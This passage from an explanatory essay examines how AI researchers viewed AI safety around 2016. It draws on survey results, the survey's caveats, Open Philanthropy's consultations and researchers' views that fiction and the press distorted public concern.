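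| Is this an important problem? | Share | How valuable is it to work on now, compared with other problems in AI? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% | Much less valuable | 22% |
| Not important | 19% | Less valuable | 41% |
| Moderately important | 31% | As valuable | 28% |
| Very important | 34% | More valuable | 7% |
| Among the most important | 5% | Much more valuable | 1.4% |

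Seventy per cent of respondents thought the problem at least moderately important, but 63% thought it less valuable to work on than other problems. Respondents could consistently hold both opinions if they thought the danger was real but distant. Nearly half wanted society to give safety research in general a higher priority, and 11% or 12% wanted it to have a lower one. The survey defined safety research broadly enough to include making algorithms easier to understand.

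We can learn little about Skynet from the result, because the participants were judging Russell's version of the argument with the film version already removed. It does suggest that the field was less dismissive than Etzioni believed. However, four in five of the people invited did not answer, and those who did had fewer citations on average. The survey's funders, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, also all wanted more work on the subject, and Dafoe was one of the researchers who ran it.

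The first dated kill switch story appeared on 3 June, a little over halfway through the survey, so anyone with the original records could compare answers from before and after that date. The published tables do not include this comparison. A large shift would be the first direct sign that the stories had influenced researchers' opinions, although people who answer late may differ from those who answer early in other ways.

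According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 about a later round of the same survey said that researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The median answer in 2016 had also been 5%, for an outcome the survey called "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

### Fear of looking foolish

Karnofsky's recollections suggest that embarrassment made some AI researchers reluctant to discuss AI safety well before June 2016. Around 2013, he got the impression from friends that their colleagues in AI were uninterested in MIRI's topics, or were reluctant to discuss them "for fear of appearing unserious to others". This is second-hand, but he also recalls that many people he spoke to found MIRI's ideas "wacky" and "silly", which would be enough to make an ambitious young scientist cautious. People in the field often suppose that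 pictures of the Terminator kept serious researchers away, but Karnofsky doesn't mention films or newspapers.

Scepticism among AI researchers may have been weaker by then. In the spring of 2016, Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers to discuss its plans confidentially, looking in particular for sceptics, and had spoken to 25 of them by the time Karnofsky wrote. It met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected, and most people seemed broadly supportive, though few had thought about the subject much. However, researchers have a reason to be polite to a potential funder, and a few well-known people who were probably sceptical declined to talk.

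The 300 applications in 2015 also show that many academics were willing to put their names to this work when funding was available. Some strong applicants withdrew, but Open Philanthropy's explanation was the size of the grants rather than stigma. The institute had told finalists that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance, and they may not have thought a long proposal was worth writing for that sum.

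Science fiction may also have given researchers an easy argument to knock down. Open Philanthropy looked for the best case against worrying in its 2015 review, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and was disappointed. It agreed with Russell that many critics had attacked the idea of conscious machines with bad feelings but had not addressed machines that faithfully pursue a badly written goal. A researcher who knew only the first idea, from films or newspapers, could dismiss the whole subject in good conscience.

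The 2016 survey asked researchers what they thought other people had got wrong. *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?* (Grace, 2017) reports that most of the 118 who replied thought concern about AI rests largely on misunderstandings. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) sorts the explanations that 74 of them wrote. The most common complaints were that people overestimate what AI can already do and underestimate how far it is from general intelligence. Eleven mentioned the belief that AI will rule or fight people, seven blamed fiction, and five blamed poor reporting.

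Fiction and the press thus ranked fairly low on the researchers' list. The categories overlap, though, because someone who overestimates today's machines may well have got that impression from a newspaper. Grace also admitted that the question was too broad. "People's concerns" could mean Russell's argument about badly specified goals or, as she put it, "reporters' concerns about killer sex robots", and nobody can tell which each researcher had in mind.
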